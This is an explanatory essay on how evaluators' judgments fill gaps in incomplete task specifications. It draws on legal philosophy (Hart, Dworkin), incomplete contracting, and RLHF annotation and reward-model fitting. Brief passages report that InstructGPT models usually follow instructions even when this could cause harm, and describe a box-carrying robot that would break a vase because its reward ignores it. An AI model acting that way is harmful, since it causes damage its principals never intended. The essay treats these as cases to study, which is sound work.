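# How Evaluators' Judgments Complete an Incomplete Task Specification

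## What an incomplete task description leaves undecided

A task specification is a statement of what someone wants a system to produce. Examples include the instruction a user types, the principles a company sets for its model's behaviour, and the criteria a grader uses to mark an answer. Few specifications cover every output the system might produce. People who ask for a summary rarely give a maximum length, and people who ask for a holiday plan rarely say whether it should mention visas. When the specification doesn't settle whether an output counts as a success, somebody still has to decide. These decisions matter for language models because developers both train and test the models on scored outputs.

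*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training procedure. A model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and people judge which is better. The person who scores outputs, or who sets the rule for scoring them, is the evaluator. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, on many of these judgments to predict a score for any output, including those no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This first model is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt.

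Testing does not change the model. The tester collects the model's outputs on a fixed set of tasks, has each one marked, and reports the average mark or the share that passed. The marks may come from a person or from an automated grader, which is either a program that runs checks or another language model. When the grader is automated, the evaluator is whoever wrote the checks or the grading instructions.

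Neither procedure allows the answer "the description does not settle this", because an average needs a mark for every output in it and a training step needs a reward. The tester can drop the undecided cases, but the average then covers a different set of outputs. Recording a tie does not avoid the problem either, since a tie is a judgment that the two outputs are equally good.

### The written specification as a partial function

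A partial function assigns a value to some members of a set and none to the rest. For example, 1/x has a value for every number except zero. The written specification of a task, meaning everything anyone has stated about it before scoring begins, is also a partial function. Let Y be the set of all outputs a system could produce for the task. The written specification S assigns "pass" to some members of Y, "fail" to some, and no value to the others, which make up the gap.

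A completion is one way of deciding the cases in the gap. If c is the completion that an evaluator adopts, the verdicts that reach the training run or the test are:

- E(y) = S(y), where S has a value for the output y
- E(y) = c(y), where y lies in the gap

E is the effective specification. Unlike S it has a value everywhere, and it is E that fixes the target, which is what training rewards or a test counts as success. (An evaluator can also misapply the part that S does settle, for instance by passing a summary in French when the instruction asked for English. That is a mistake and has nothing to do with completing a gap.)

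The same definitions apply to comparisons, where the members of the set are pairs of outputs and the values are "the first is better" and "the second is better". Gaps tend to be larger for comparisons. For example, two summaries may both plainly pass, yet the instruction may give no basis for ranking them.

Discretion is the latitude an evaluator has to choose among completions. Ten undecided outputs, each of which can pass or fail, allow 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, completions. But evaluators seldom decide case by case. An evaluator who passes everything up to a certain length, and has ten outputs of different lengths to mark, can reach only eleven distinct sets of verdicts, one for each possible cutoff. Following a rule greatly narrows the choice, but the evaluator still has to choose the rule. Researchers can also measure discretion formally from the verdicts evaluators give.

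Evaluators often complete a specification without noticing. The AI developer Anthropic advises teams to write evaluations early because two engineers can read the same initial specification and form different ideas of how the system should treat edge cases, and a set of evaluations settles which idea holds. Whoever writes the evaluations therefore decides for the whole team how the system should treat those cases.

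### Two summaries of one report

For example, the instruction might be "Summarise this incident report for a busy manager", and the report might concern a payment system that failed for forty minutes. Engineers traced the failure to an expired certificate, renewed it and restored the service. On the last page, they add that they have not yet ruled out a second fault in the backup system.

Output A has three lines. It covers what failed, for how long and how the engineers fixed it, but omits the caveat. Output B has twelve lines and keeps the caveat.

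The instruction rules out some responses, such as a summary of a different report, a copy of the whole document, or a summary that reports forty minutes as four hours. A and B have none of these faults, and the instruction leaves the choice between them open for several reasons.

One kind of gap is a question the task description never addresses, such as whether a summary must keep the original's caveats. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this underspecification, and define it as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In their example, a developer writes detailed instructions for a travel adviser, covering its tone and its refusal to handle bookings, but never mentions weather warnings or entry requirements. Such requirements are easy to miss because many are conditional, such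 as a visa, which matters only to someone crossing a border.

An evaluator who passes whatever the instruction does not forbid is still adding a rule to the task description, and that rule would also pass a summary written entirely in rhyme. Other evaluators add requirements that the instruction does not state. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, also requires what a user would reasonably expect without asking for it. In its example, a user moving from Florida to Minnesota should get guidance on cold weather whether or not the request mentions winter.

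Criteria can also conflict. The word "summarise" calls for both brevity and fidelity to what matters in the source, and the caveat makes these conflict. A does well on brevity but arguably fails on fidelity. A function cannot have two values for the same input, so a specification that yields both verdicts, with no rule for which takes priority, in effect yields none. Longer documents have the same problem. *Stress-testing* means searching a developer's written principles for such cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) lists contradictions between principles, too little detail to tell a better response from a worse one, and ambiguous wording. Annotators, the people hired to compare outputs, then have to settle such cases themselves, which according to *Mind the Gap* (2026) brings substantial discretion into the ranking.

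Vague words also leave parts of the task undecided. "Busy" may mean that the manager has thirty seconds to read, which favours A, or equally that the manager has no time to come back with questions, which favours B. "Manager" is also vague, since the head of the payments team and the head of marketing need different things from the same report. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists attributes that user requests commonly lack. The summary instruction lacks several of them, including the length, the level of detail and the reader's expertise.

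Even if everyone agreed on what "busy" means, and that brevity and caveats are both good, the instruction would not settle how long a summary can be before it stops being short, or how many extra lines a caveat is worth. A numerical score also needs someone to set a pass mark. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a method for building grading criteria, grades spreadsheets from 0 to 4, and counts 3.5 or more as a pass and anything below 3 as a fail. A spreadsheet at 3.2 is neither, so anyone who needed a yes or no would have to move one of those thresholds.

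Two careful evaluators may rank A and B differently. One imagines a manager who receives forty of these reports a week, will read only three lines of each, and can check the full report if anything looks odd. This evaluator ranks A first. The other imagines a manager who must decide this afternoon whether to tell customers that the trouble is over. For that manager, the possible second fault is the most important thing in the document, and the nine extra lines take less than a minute to read. This evaluator ranks B first. Both have followed the instruction, and rereading its eight words will not resolve their disagreement.

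Zhang and colleagues reproduce a similar real comparison, between two responses to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response goes through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. The annotators split over which they preferred.

### How the same instruction yields opposite rankings

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, describe more exactly what the two evaluators are doing. They treat a prompt as a partial specification of the user's intent, and define an output's utility relative to an intent rather than to a prompt. An annotator who compares two outputs therefore first infers what the user wanted, usually without stating it, and judges the outputs by that. If several intents are possible, an ideal annotator weights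 an output's utility under each intent by how likely that intent is.

The summaries can serve as a worked case, with invented numbers. Suppose the manager wants either a quick overview or a basis for a decision. For the overview, A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. For the decision, A is worth 1 and B is worth 3. Let q be the probability that the manager wants the overview. The expected advantage of A over B is then

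q × (3 − 2) + (1 − q) × (1 − 3) = 3q − 2,

which is positive when q is greater than two thirds. An evaluator who puts q at 0.8 gets an advantage of 0.4 and ranks A first. One who puts it at 0.5 gets −0.5 and ranks B first. These two agree completely about how good each summary would be for each kind of manager. All they disagree about is which kind of manager wrote the request, and the request does not contain that information.

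Evaluators can also disagree about the utilities themselves, such as how bad it is to leave out a caveat when someone has a decision to make. An added sentence of context ("she has to decide today whether to notify customers") would settle the disagreement about intent but not this one, so it helps to distinguish the two. When more context would end a dispute, the easiest remedy is probably to ask the user.

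Pitis and colleagues connect this to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic value judgments. A judgment is basic if the person making it means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. "A is better than B" is non-basic because, as the arithmetic shows, a change of circumstances reverses it. They suspect that many, perhaps most, of the comparisons annotators make are non-basic. One of their examples is a medical question whose better answer may depend on whether a doctor asked it. A record of only the verdict omits the circumstances the annotator had in mind.

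### Checking a description for gaps

Ivan Bercovich's *Good Benchmarks* (2026) draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. It calls a problem well specified if two experts who read the description would write checking programs that accept exactly the same outputs. Such a description leaves essentially no gap in the sense used above.

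The summary instruction fails this test. One expert might check that the summary has at most five lines, while another might check that it mentions the backup system. Summary A passes only the first check, and Summary B passes only the second. In Bercovich's view, when an instruction allows several reasonable approaches, either the checker should accept all of them or the author should tighten the instruction.

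People often tighten a specification with a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. A rubric narrows the gap, but it is itself a written specification and can have gaps of its own. Hasanbeig and colleagues show this with an invented task in which a user asks for a Total column in one sheet of a workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric has three criteria: the column exists, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet has changed. One attempt computes the totals with live formulas, while another pastes in the same numbers as constants, which will be wrong as soon as anybody edits the data. Both get full marks because no criterion covers the difference. A third attempt restyles a header on another sheet, and whether that counts as changing the sheet depends on who is grading.

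Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that graders can find such faults only by applying the criteria to attempts that differ, not by reading the rubric alone. This method seems right, but it has a limit. Any two attempts differ in countless ways, down to the width of the columns, and a gap in the rubric matters only where the difference is material. Judging which differences are material again falls to the evaluator.

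### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some task descriptions leave far more open than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts the alignment researcher Jan Leike's scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. The table orders five tasks from crisp to fuzzy.

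| Task | What is settled before scoring | What the evaluator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a given theorem | Each step must follow from earlier ones | How much detail a step needs |
| Repair a program so that its tests pass | The tests pass or they do not | The choice of tests, made in advance |
| Say whether a photograph contains a bus | The ordinary cases, though few people could state the rule | Toy buses, a bus reflected in a window |
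| Summarise an incident report for a busy manager | The subject and the facts | Length, caveats, the reader's needs |
| Make a game more fun | Next to nothing | What fun is, and for whom |

Bercovich would reject the last of these as a benchmark task because its grading is subjective. Developers cannot always exclude such tasks from training, because users ask for summaries and advice whether or not anyone can grade them objectively.

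The scale from crisp to fuzzy does not measure how hard a task is. A proof may take years and still be crisp. Bowkis and colleagues count spotting a bus as fuzzy, even though it takes no effort, because it is hard to say precisely why the answer is correct. They also distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well, like this one, from those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Many tasks belong at more than one point on the scale. *EverydayBench* splits each task into criteria and sorts them by the kind of check they need. Direct tests check arithmetic and file structure, a comparison with the pages the agent cited checks claims about current web content, and a rubric that calls for judgement checks whether a recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs. A task that looks clear-cut can also contain judgement calls. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming,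 in which a program searches for situations that make a model misbehave. The output is a count of failures, but somebody had to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read unclear transcripts.

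## When an evaluator's verdict can be wrong

Training runs and test averages include mistaken verdicts along with correct ones. If an evaluator passes a French summary by oversight, it still counts as a success. Evaluators therefore set the target even when they judge badly. A stronger claim is that the evaluator's judgment is the specification, so no verdict can be mistaken. A developer who accepts this claim has no reason to check verdicts. Otherwise, the developer needs a standard to check them against.

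Three positions are possible. They differ over where a standard exists that a verdict could match or miss.

- The constitutive view is that no such standard exists apart from the verdicts. An output is good because the evaluator judged it good.
- The intention view is that a standard exists for every output, namely what the person who set the task wanted. A verdict is evidence of this, and evidence can mislead.
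- The gap view is that a standard exists only for outputs that the written specification or the task-setter's known intention settles. For the others, the verdict makes the standard.

### Arguments for each view

The main argument for the constitutive view is that verdicts are final. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) describes how this argument applies to a supreme court in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*. Once the court has ruled, saying that it was wrong changes nobody's rights or duties, so distinguishing a final ruling from a correct one seems pedantic. Hart quotes Bishop Hoadly, who held that the real lawgiver is whoever has absolute authority to interpret the law. Similarly, a complaint that an annotator misjudged Summary A changes no reward unless somebody changes the verdict.

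Some questions also seem to have no answer beyond the one annotators give. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis of training on human judgments, Coyne (2026) points out that people who say which output they prefer need not be giving evidence about anything. Under what Coyne calls the authority model, annotators can settle such questions because of who they are, and designers then have reason to act on the answer even if they disagree with it. Coyne grants this authority only to a random or representative sample of the public, not to a lone annotator. Coyne also requires that the designers have agreed to defer to the group and that its answers amount to a reasonable view of, say, harmfulness.

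The intention view fits much of what developers do. In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, a model trained on human comparisons, OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne calls this the extension model because the annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, an arrangement that makes sense only if annotators can be wrong.

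In the same year, Anthropic's researchers instead let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne reads this as treating verdicts as independent evidence. Such verdicts can also be wrong, but designers have to weigh them against their own judgment, whereas under the extension model they can overrule an annotator whenever they disagree.

The intention view faces a difficulty because the task-setter may have had no intention about the case in question. Hart's example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The people who made the rule were thinking of cars and buses, and decided to exclude them for the sake of peace and quiet. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. Nobody has yet weighed the child's pleasure against the quiet, so there is no earlier decision to discover, and whoever decides whether to allow the car makes the original aim more definite.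 A manager who asked for a summary without knowing that the report ended with a caveat may be in the same position as the rule-makers.

A defender of the intention view could reply that the standard is what the manager would have wanted on reflection. This would settle many cases the manager never considered, such as a summary in rhyme, which almost any manager would reject. It probably wouldn't settle every case, because the same manager might prefer A after thinking about the forty other reports that week, and B after thinking about the customers.

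### A scorer and a game of "scorer's discretion"

Hart supports something close to the gap view with a comparison to games. Players can keep score without an official by applying the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree. Appointing a scorer whose rulings are final ends disputes sooner, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk or careless scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is a mistake.

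Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. This scorer cannot make a mistake, because no score is correct apart from the one the scorer chooses. Hart allows that people might enjoy such a game if the scorer were fairly regular, but it would be a different game from cricket.

Cricket and scorer's discretion, a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says, could produce identical score sheets. But a cricket player who says "that wasn't a run" is applying the same rule as the scorer, though without official effect. In scorer's discretion, a player can only predict what the scorer will say. Most evaluation resembles cricket in this respect. If an evaluator passes a summary that reports forty minutes as four hours, someone who objects is applying the instruction, not predicting the evaluator's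 next verdict.

Hart thinks every general rule has a core of settled meaning and an area of doubt, which he calls its open texture, where the scorer has to choose. The core makes mistakes possible, and it has to govern most rulings in practice. An occasional bad ruling doesn't change the game, but if the scorer regularly ignores the rule and the players go along with it, they are playing a different game, "scorer's discretion". Similarly, if a model is trained on verdicts that routinely contradict the developer's published principles, those principles no longer describe what the model is being trained to do.

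### Dworkin's reply

Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin objected to the idea that judges are free to choose when the rules don't settle a case. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) distinguished three meanings of discretion, as *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) recounts. Sometimes it means only that a decision takes judgment, as when a lieutenant tells a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. Sometimes it means that no other official can reverse the decision. In the strong sense, it means that the authority has set no standard for the decision, as when the lieutenant tells the sergeant to pick any five men.

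Dworkin argued that judges do not have strong discretion just because they must use judgment or because their decisions are final. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he thought that legal realists, who took the law to be whatever courts decide, confused finality with infallibility, and that Hart moved too quickly from the fact that hard cases require judgment to the conclusion that judges go beyond the law to decide them.

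For Dworkin, principles still bind the judge in these cases. His standard example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a man who had murdered his grandfather stood to inherit under the will. According to *Dworkin on Hart*, a set of Pomona College course notes, the judges found in the law a principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing, so they could refuse him the inheritance without saying they were setting the law aside. Unlike a rule, a principle does not settle a case by itself, and a judge has to weigh it against others.

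Dworkin would reply that an unwritten principle still governs the choice between the two summaries. A summary should not leave its reader with a false picture, and a reader of Summary A would think the trouble was over. Ranking A first might then be a mistake, even though the instruction never mentions caveats. An evaluator who prefers A can accept the principle and answer that brevity outweighs it for this reader. Whether that verdict can be wrong then depends on whether there is a correct way to weigh the two. In an early reply, *The Model of Principles*, Christie (1968) rejected Dworkin's conclusion that principles leave judges no discretion, and the Pomona notes also express doubt that principles could decide every hard case. Principles seem more likely to narrow the range of choice than to remove it.

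Neither Hart nor Dworkin thought that discretion means doing as one likes. Shiner notes that even Dworkin's sergeant, who is free to pick any five men, must still meet standards of rationality, fairness and effectiveness. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* reports that Hart, in a 1956 essay, described discretion as reasoned and constrained, somewhere between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. An evaluator who tosses a coin to choose between A and B is not exercising discretion in this sense.

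Shiner defends Hart by arguing that the patrol example depends on a chain of command. Hart was mostly interested in courts that follow earlier decisions by courts at their own level, and those courts have no superior like the lieutenant. This is a fair point about judges, but annotators do have a superior. The developer writes their instructions and can reject their work, so Dworkin's distinction may fit annotators better than it fits courts. "Which summary better follows our guidelines?" resembles the order to take the five most experienced men, and "Which do you prefer?" resembles the order to pick any five.

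### Terms that a contract leaves unwritten

Contract law also addresses what binds people when a text is silent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would state the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and lawyers regard such contracts as routinely impossible, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill it in later.

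Even a contract that looks complete may fail to say what the parties meant. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's examples, a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The wording requires delivery even if a hurricane destroys the crop, and payment even if the peas are rotten, though the parties intended neither.

Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. A vase appears in its path, and because the reward function does not mention vases, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Both sides can infer these terms in advance. The worker knows she must avoid breakages, and the principal knows he cannot demand the boxes if he locks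 her out.

An evaluator's verdict can be wrong even on a point the written specification doesn't address. If everyone who commissions an incident summary expects prose, an evaluator who passes one in rhyme makes a mistake, although no written criterion forbids rhyme. The evaluator's verdict may therefore decide what is right in only a small share of the cases the written specification leaves open.

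Norms also don't cover every case, and they vary from place to place. The boxes may contain medical equipment that patients need urgently, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred to the patients. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can predict which actions a given community would condemn, rather than machines with one community's values built in. They also accept that a human agent will sometimes be unable to tell, and will need lawyers or a court to resolve the matter.

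### How far annotators resemble judges

In 2025 and 2026, several papers applied these legal ideas to language models. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges. In their example, a user feels tired and cannot concentrate. An annotator might care most about accuracy, about referring the user to a doctor or about not causing alarm, and each priority favours a different reply. Like a judge, the annotator has to apply broad principles to unforeseen cases and decide which principle prevails.

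In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares the model itself to a judge and its training data to precedent. Caputo also describes a process that annotation lacks. When precedent supports several rules equally well, the judge chooses among them based on considerations such as justice or policy, then gives reasons that later judges can use.

Annotators usually pick a response without giving reasons, so the record does not show which principle decided the choice or how they would have judged a different wording. It also lacks the evidence Hart uses to tell whether someone is following a rule. A baby may push a chess piece to the right square by chance, but an adult who makes the same move would cite the rule if challenged and object to a move that broke it. A click alone does not show whether an annotator applied a principle or made a choice that happened to agree with it.

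Annotation also has no regular appeals process. Buyl and colleagues contrast annotation with legal systems, which develop slowly through individual cases and so leave time for review and correction. Developers sometimes intervene, as OpenAI's researchers did in their chat room, but for their own purposes. The user who wrote the prompt normally has no way to contest the verdict.

Unlike a judge, who must take account of earlier rulings, an annotator does not have to follow other annotators' verdicts. Annotators are closer to Hart's scorer, whose rulings do not bind later scorers either. But their verdicts can affect far more cases than a scorer's, because a deployed model can repeat the resulting pattern across millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues, who also measured how often verdicts go against agreed principles, warn that alignment could become a "kangaroo court" if nobody examines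 annotators' discretion.

The comparison also assumes that annotators know which standard to apply, as judges generally do, but Coyne doubts this. OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear whether to go by company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards. Coyne thinks that the resulting verdicts mix all three, which may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This mixture also makes mistakes hard to identify. An annotator who approves a reply that quotes an offensive song lyric may have misapplied company policy or accurately reported a personal opinion.

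Coyne proposes deciding separately for each question whose judgment counts. The correct medication dose is a matter of fact. Whether a lyric is offensive depends on the community's standards, so verdicts are evidence of those standards. Whether a model should sound excited or neutral is mostly for its developer to choose, and whether it should take a stance on a political controversy is better left to a representative group. One reply can raise several of these questions, so an evaluator may be wrong about the dose but make a legitimate choice about the tone.

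Coyne also sees a risk that developers will misdescribe what annotators do. A developer might present annotators as independent judges while still selecting and overruling them. Responsibility for a harmful output would then seem to lie with the annotators, although the developer had kept most of the control.

### Telling a mistake from a choice

Suppose an evaluator ranks Summary A, the three-line version without the caveat, above Summary B. The ranking is a mistake if it conflicts with a standard the evaluator was already bound by, such as the facts, the guidelines or the manager's known wishes. If no such standard applies, the ranking fills a gap in the task specification.

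| Evidence | What it shows about ranking A first |
|---|---|
| The evaluator believed that B's caveat had no basis in the report, but it is on the last page | A mistake of fact |
| The evaluators' guidelines say that summaries must mention unresolved faults | A mistake in applying the written specification |
| Before seeing either summary, the manager wrote that she must decide today whether to notify customers | A mistake about what she wanted |
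| Incident summaries at this company always mention unresolved faults, and managers complain if one does not | A mistake about a shared norm |
| The evaluator's own rule is never to omit an open risk, and on being reminded of it the evaluator withdraws the verdict | A slip in applying the evaluator's own completion |
| A second evaluator ranks B first | Nothing by itself |
| The manager reads both summaries and says she prefers B | Little, unless she can point to an earlier need |

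The manager's message shows that the verdict was wrong, even if the evaluator never saw the message and so was not careless. When the manager reacts only after reading both summaries, she may be forming a preference on the spot, as the park's rule-makers would on first seeing the toy car. Her answer can still guide the next summary.

Disagreement between evaluators is weak evidence that either is wrong, because two careful people can complete the same instruction differently. Agreement does not prove them right either, since they can share a mistake. To find out whether an evaluator broke their own rule, developers have to ask them about the verdict, ideally when they give it. An evaluator who answers "I forgot" has made a slip, while one who answers "I no longer think that matters" has adopted a different rule.

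Sometimes the guidelines conflict with what the manager wanted. If they told evaluators to leave out caveats, an evaluator who ranked A first applied them correctly. The fault is then in the guidelines, as it was in the contract for peas, and correcting the evaluator would not fix it.

A single verdict can also combine a mistake with a choice. In the earlier arithmetic, q was the probability that the manager wanted a quick overview, and A's expected advantage over B was 3q − 2. An evaluator who estimated q at 0.8 therefore ranked A first. Suppose the company's records show that only 30% of managers who send such requests want an overview. Then the evaluator's estimate was a mistake. With q at 0.3, the advantage is −1.1, so B ranks first.

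The evaluator might accept the correction and still prefer A, reasoning that omitting the caveat does little harm. If A is worth 2.8 rather than 1 to a manager with a decision to make, and the other values stay the same, the advantage is 0.3 × (3 − 2) + 0.7 × (2.8 − 3) = 0.16, and A ranks first again. The records cannot disprove this, because they show what managers want but not how much a missing caveat harms them. The evaluator has chosen how much harm to assume, unless the guidelines, the manager or workplace norms had already settled it.

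## How verdicts become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model on evaluators' verdicts. It turns many thousands of verdicts into a training target in four steps. Developers instruct the evaluators, collect their comparisons, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and adjust the language model until its outputs score well. Each step settles something that the task description left open, and some of these decisions are not recorded in the data that the next step uses.

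### Instructions to the evaluators

Developers influence the verdicts before anyone compares two outputs, because they choose the evaluators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates first flagged sensitive content and ranked outputs that the researchers had already judged. The researchers favoured candidates who agreed with them, so anyone who filled gaps in the specification differently was less likely to be hired, and the dataset contains no verdicts from the candidates they rejected.

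Ouyang and colleagues also told evaluators which criteria to prioritize when criteria conflicted. While labelling the training data, evaluators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers had not used this order in training because it would sometimes require the model to refuse a request, and how readily it should refuse depends on the application.

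Suppose a user asks for an advertisement claiming that a vitamin cures flu. An evaluator following the training instructions would probably favour the output that makes the claim persuasively, but under the test instructions the same evaluator should favour one that declines the request or corrects the claim. OpenAI's goal of a helpful, truthful and harmless model was therefore in effect specified in two ways, one for the reward model and another for the reported results. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow instructions even when this could lead to harm, as one would expect from the order of priorities in the training instructions.

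The final instructions still left gaps. Evaluators could put helpfulness first if one output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical advice. They had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant. For borderline cases, the researchers told them to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the answer depended on the evaluator's own preferences.

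*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which Anthropic's researchers gave much less guidance. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them decide what "helpful", "honest" and "harmful" meant. The researchers did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

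The researchers also selected crowdworkers differently from OpenAI. They spot-checked workers' writing but did not screen for agreement, hoping that a variety of views would make up for less checking. That variety was limited, because about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data when the researchers looked for their most prolific workers. When the researchers later compared verdicts, they and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The disagreement probably came partly from carelessness and partly from different ideas of helpfulness, but the comparisons do not show how much each contributed.

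### From comparisons to labels

Much of what an evaluator thinks is lost when the verdict becomes a label. Anthropic's crowdworkers could say how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. An evaluator who found B somewhat clearer and one who found A dangerously misleading would each have added one vote for B. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that other projects also reduce graded preferences to a choice between two.

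OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Nine outputs make 36 pairs, so one contractor's reading of one prompt could enter the data as 36 verdicts. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data cannot show whether a second contractor would have read those prompts differently. Contractors also skipped prompts when the task was very unclear. This removed some of the least specified tasks from the training data, although users would still send such prompts to the finished model.

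Developers also produce some comparisons without asking an evaluator. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with "g", then asks again without that condition. The developer labels the first poem as better. Whoever designed this procedure decided that meeting the condition outweighs any other difference between the two responses in every pair it generates.

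### Fitting the reward model

The reward model assigns each output y a score r(y). Engineers usually connect scores to verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

If the two scores are equal, the probability that the evaluator prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

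Suppose evaluators compare the two summaries 100 times and choose B, the longer one with the caveat, 80 times. Let d be r(B) − r(A). The fitted d maximizes 80 × ln σ(d) + 20 × ln(1 − σ(d)), so σ(d) = 0.8. Then e^d is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and d is ln 4, or about 1.39.

This gap measures how often evaluators prefer B, which can differ from how much better B is. If 99 of 100 evaluators preferred a summary without a spelling mistake to the same summary with one, the gap would be ln 99, or about 4.6, more than three times as large. An omission that only some evaluators notice can lower a summary's reward less than a trivial flaw that everyone sees, even if the omission does far more harm.

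The gap also does not show why evaluators split. Eighty of them may firmly believe that caveats matter while twenty firmly disagree, or all of them may be torn and choose B four times in five. Combining their votes into one score produces the same gap in both cases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out two further limits in *RLBFF*, which presents a method for training reward models on explicit criteria. The score comes without an explanation, and it is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt. A score of −14.5 alone does not indicate quality, because adding the same number to every output's score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged.

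In practice, nobody collects 100 verdicts on one pair. If a pair had only one verdict, for B, and the model could fit that pair separately, the best-fitting gap between the two scores would be infinite. The gap stays finite because the reward model computes every score with the same parameters, so verdicts on similar pairs constrain one another. An estimate that evaluators would prefer one of two summaries 80% of the time therefore comes mostly from their choices between other outputs.

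These estimates can be accurate. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on verdicts not used in training. When the model was trained only on helpfulness, its predicted probabilities were close to how often the crowdworkers made each choice. A reward model can thus accurately predict what a particular group tends to choose, whether or not the group chooses well.

### Outputs that nobody scored

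The policy produces new outputs throughout training, and people cannot judge them all. OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Only the reward model scored the outputs for this second set. It had to extend the evaluators' verdicts to cases they had never seen, and the same verdicts can be extended in several ways.

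The two summaries show how. B differs from A in having nine more lines and in keeping the caveat. A reward model could reproduce the 80% preference by giving 1.39 for the caveat and nothing for length, or by giving about 0.15 for each extra line and nothing for the caveat. Consider two new summaries. C has twelve lines, padded with background, and no caveat. D has four lines and keeps the caveat. With A's score set to zero, the two reward models give these scores:

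| Summary | Lines | Caveat | Score if the caveat earns reward | Score if length earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | Yes | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| C | 12 | No | 0 | 1.39 |
| D | 4 | Yes | 1.39 | 0.15 |

Both reward models fit every verdict on A and B, but they rank C and D in opposite orders. The verdicts are themselves a partial function, so the fitting procedure fills in the ranking of C and D, guided by the other verdicts in the data and by what the network had learned earlier. Evaluators could settle the order by comparing C with D, but only if somebody thought to show them that pair.

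To test how well reward models predict the verdicts of new evaluators, Ouyang and colleagues divided their evaluators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by evaluators whose verdicts they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. So most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. This is weaker evidence about people in general, since every evaluator had passed the same screening.

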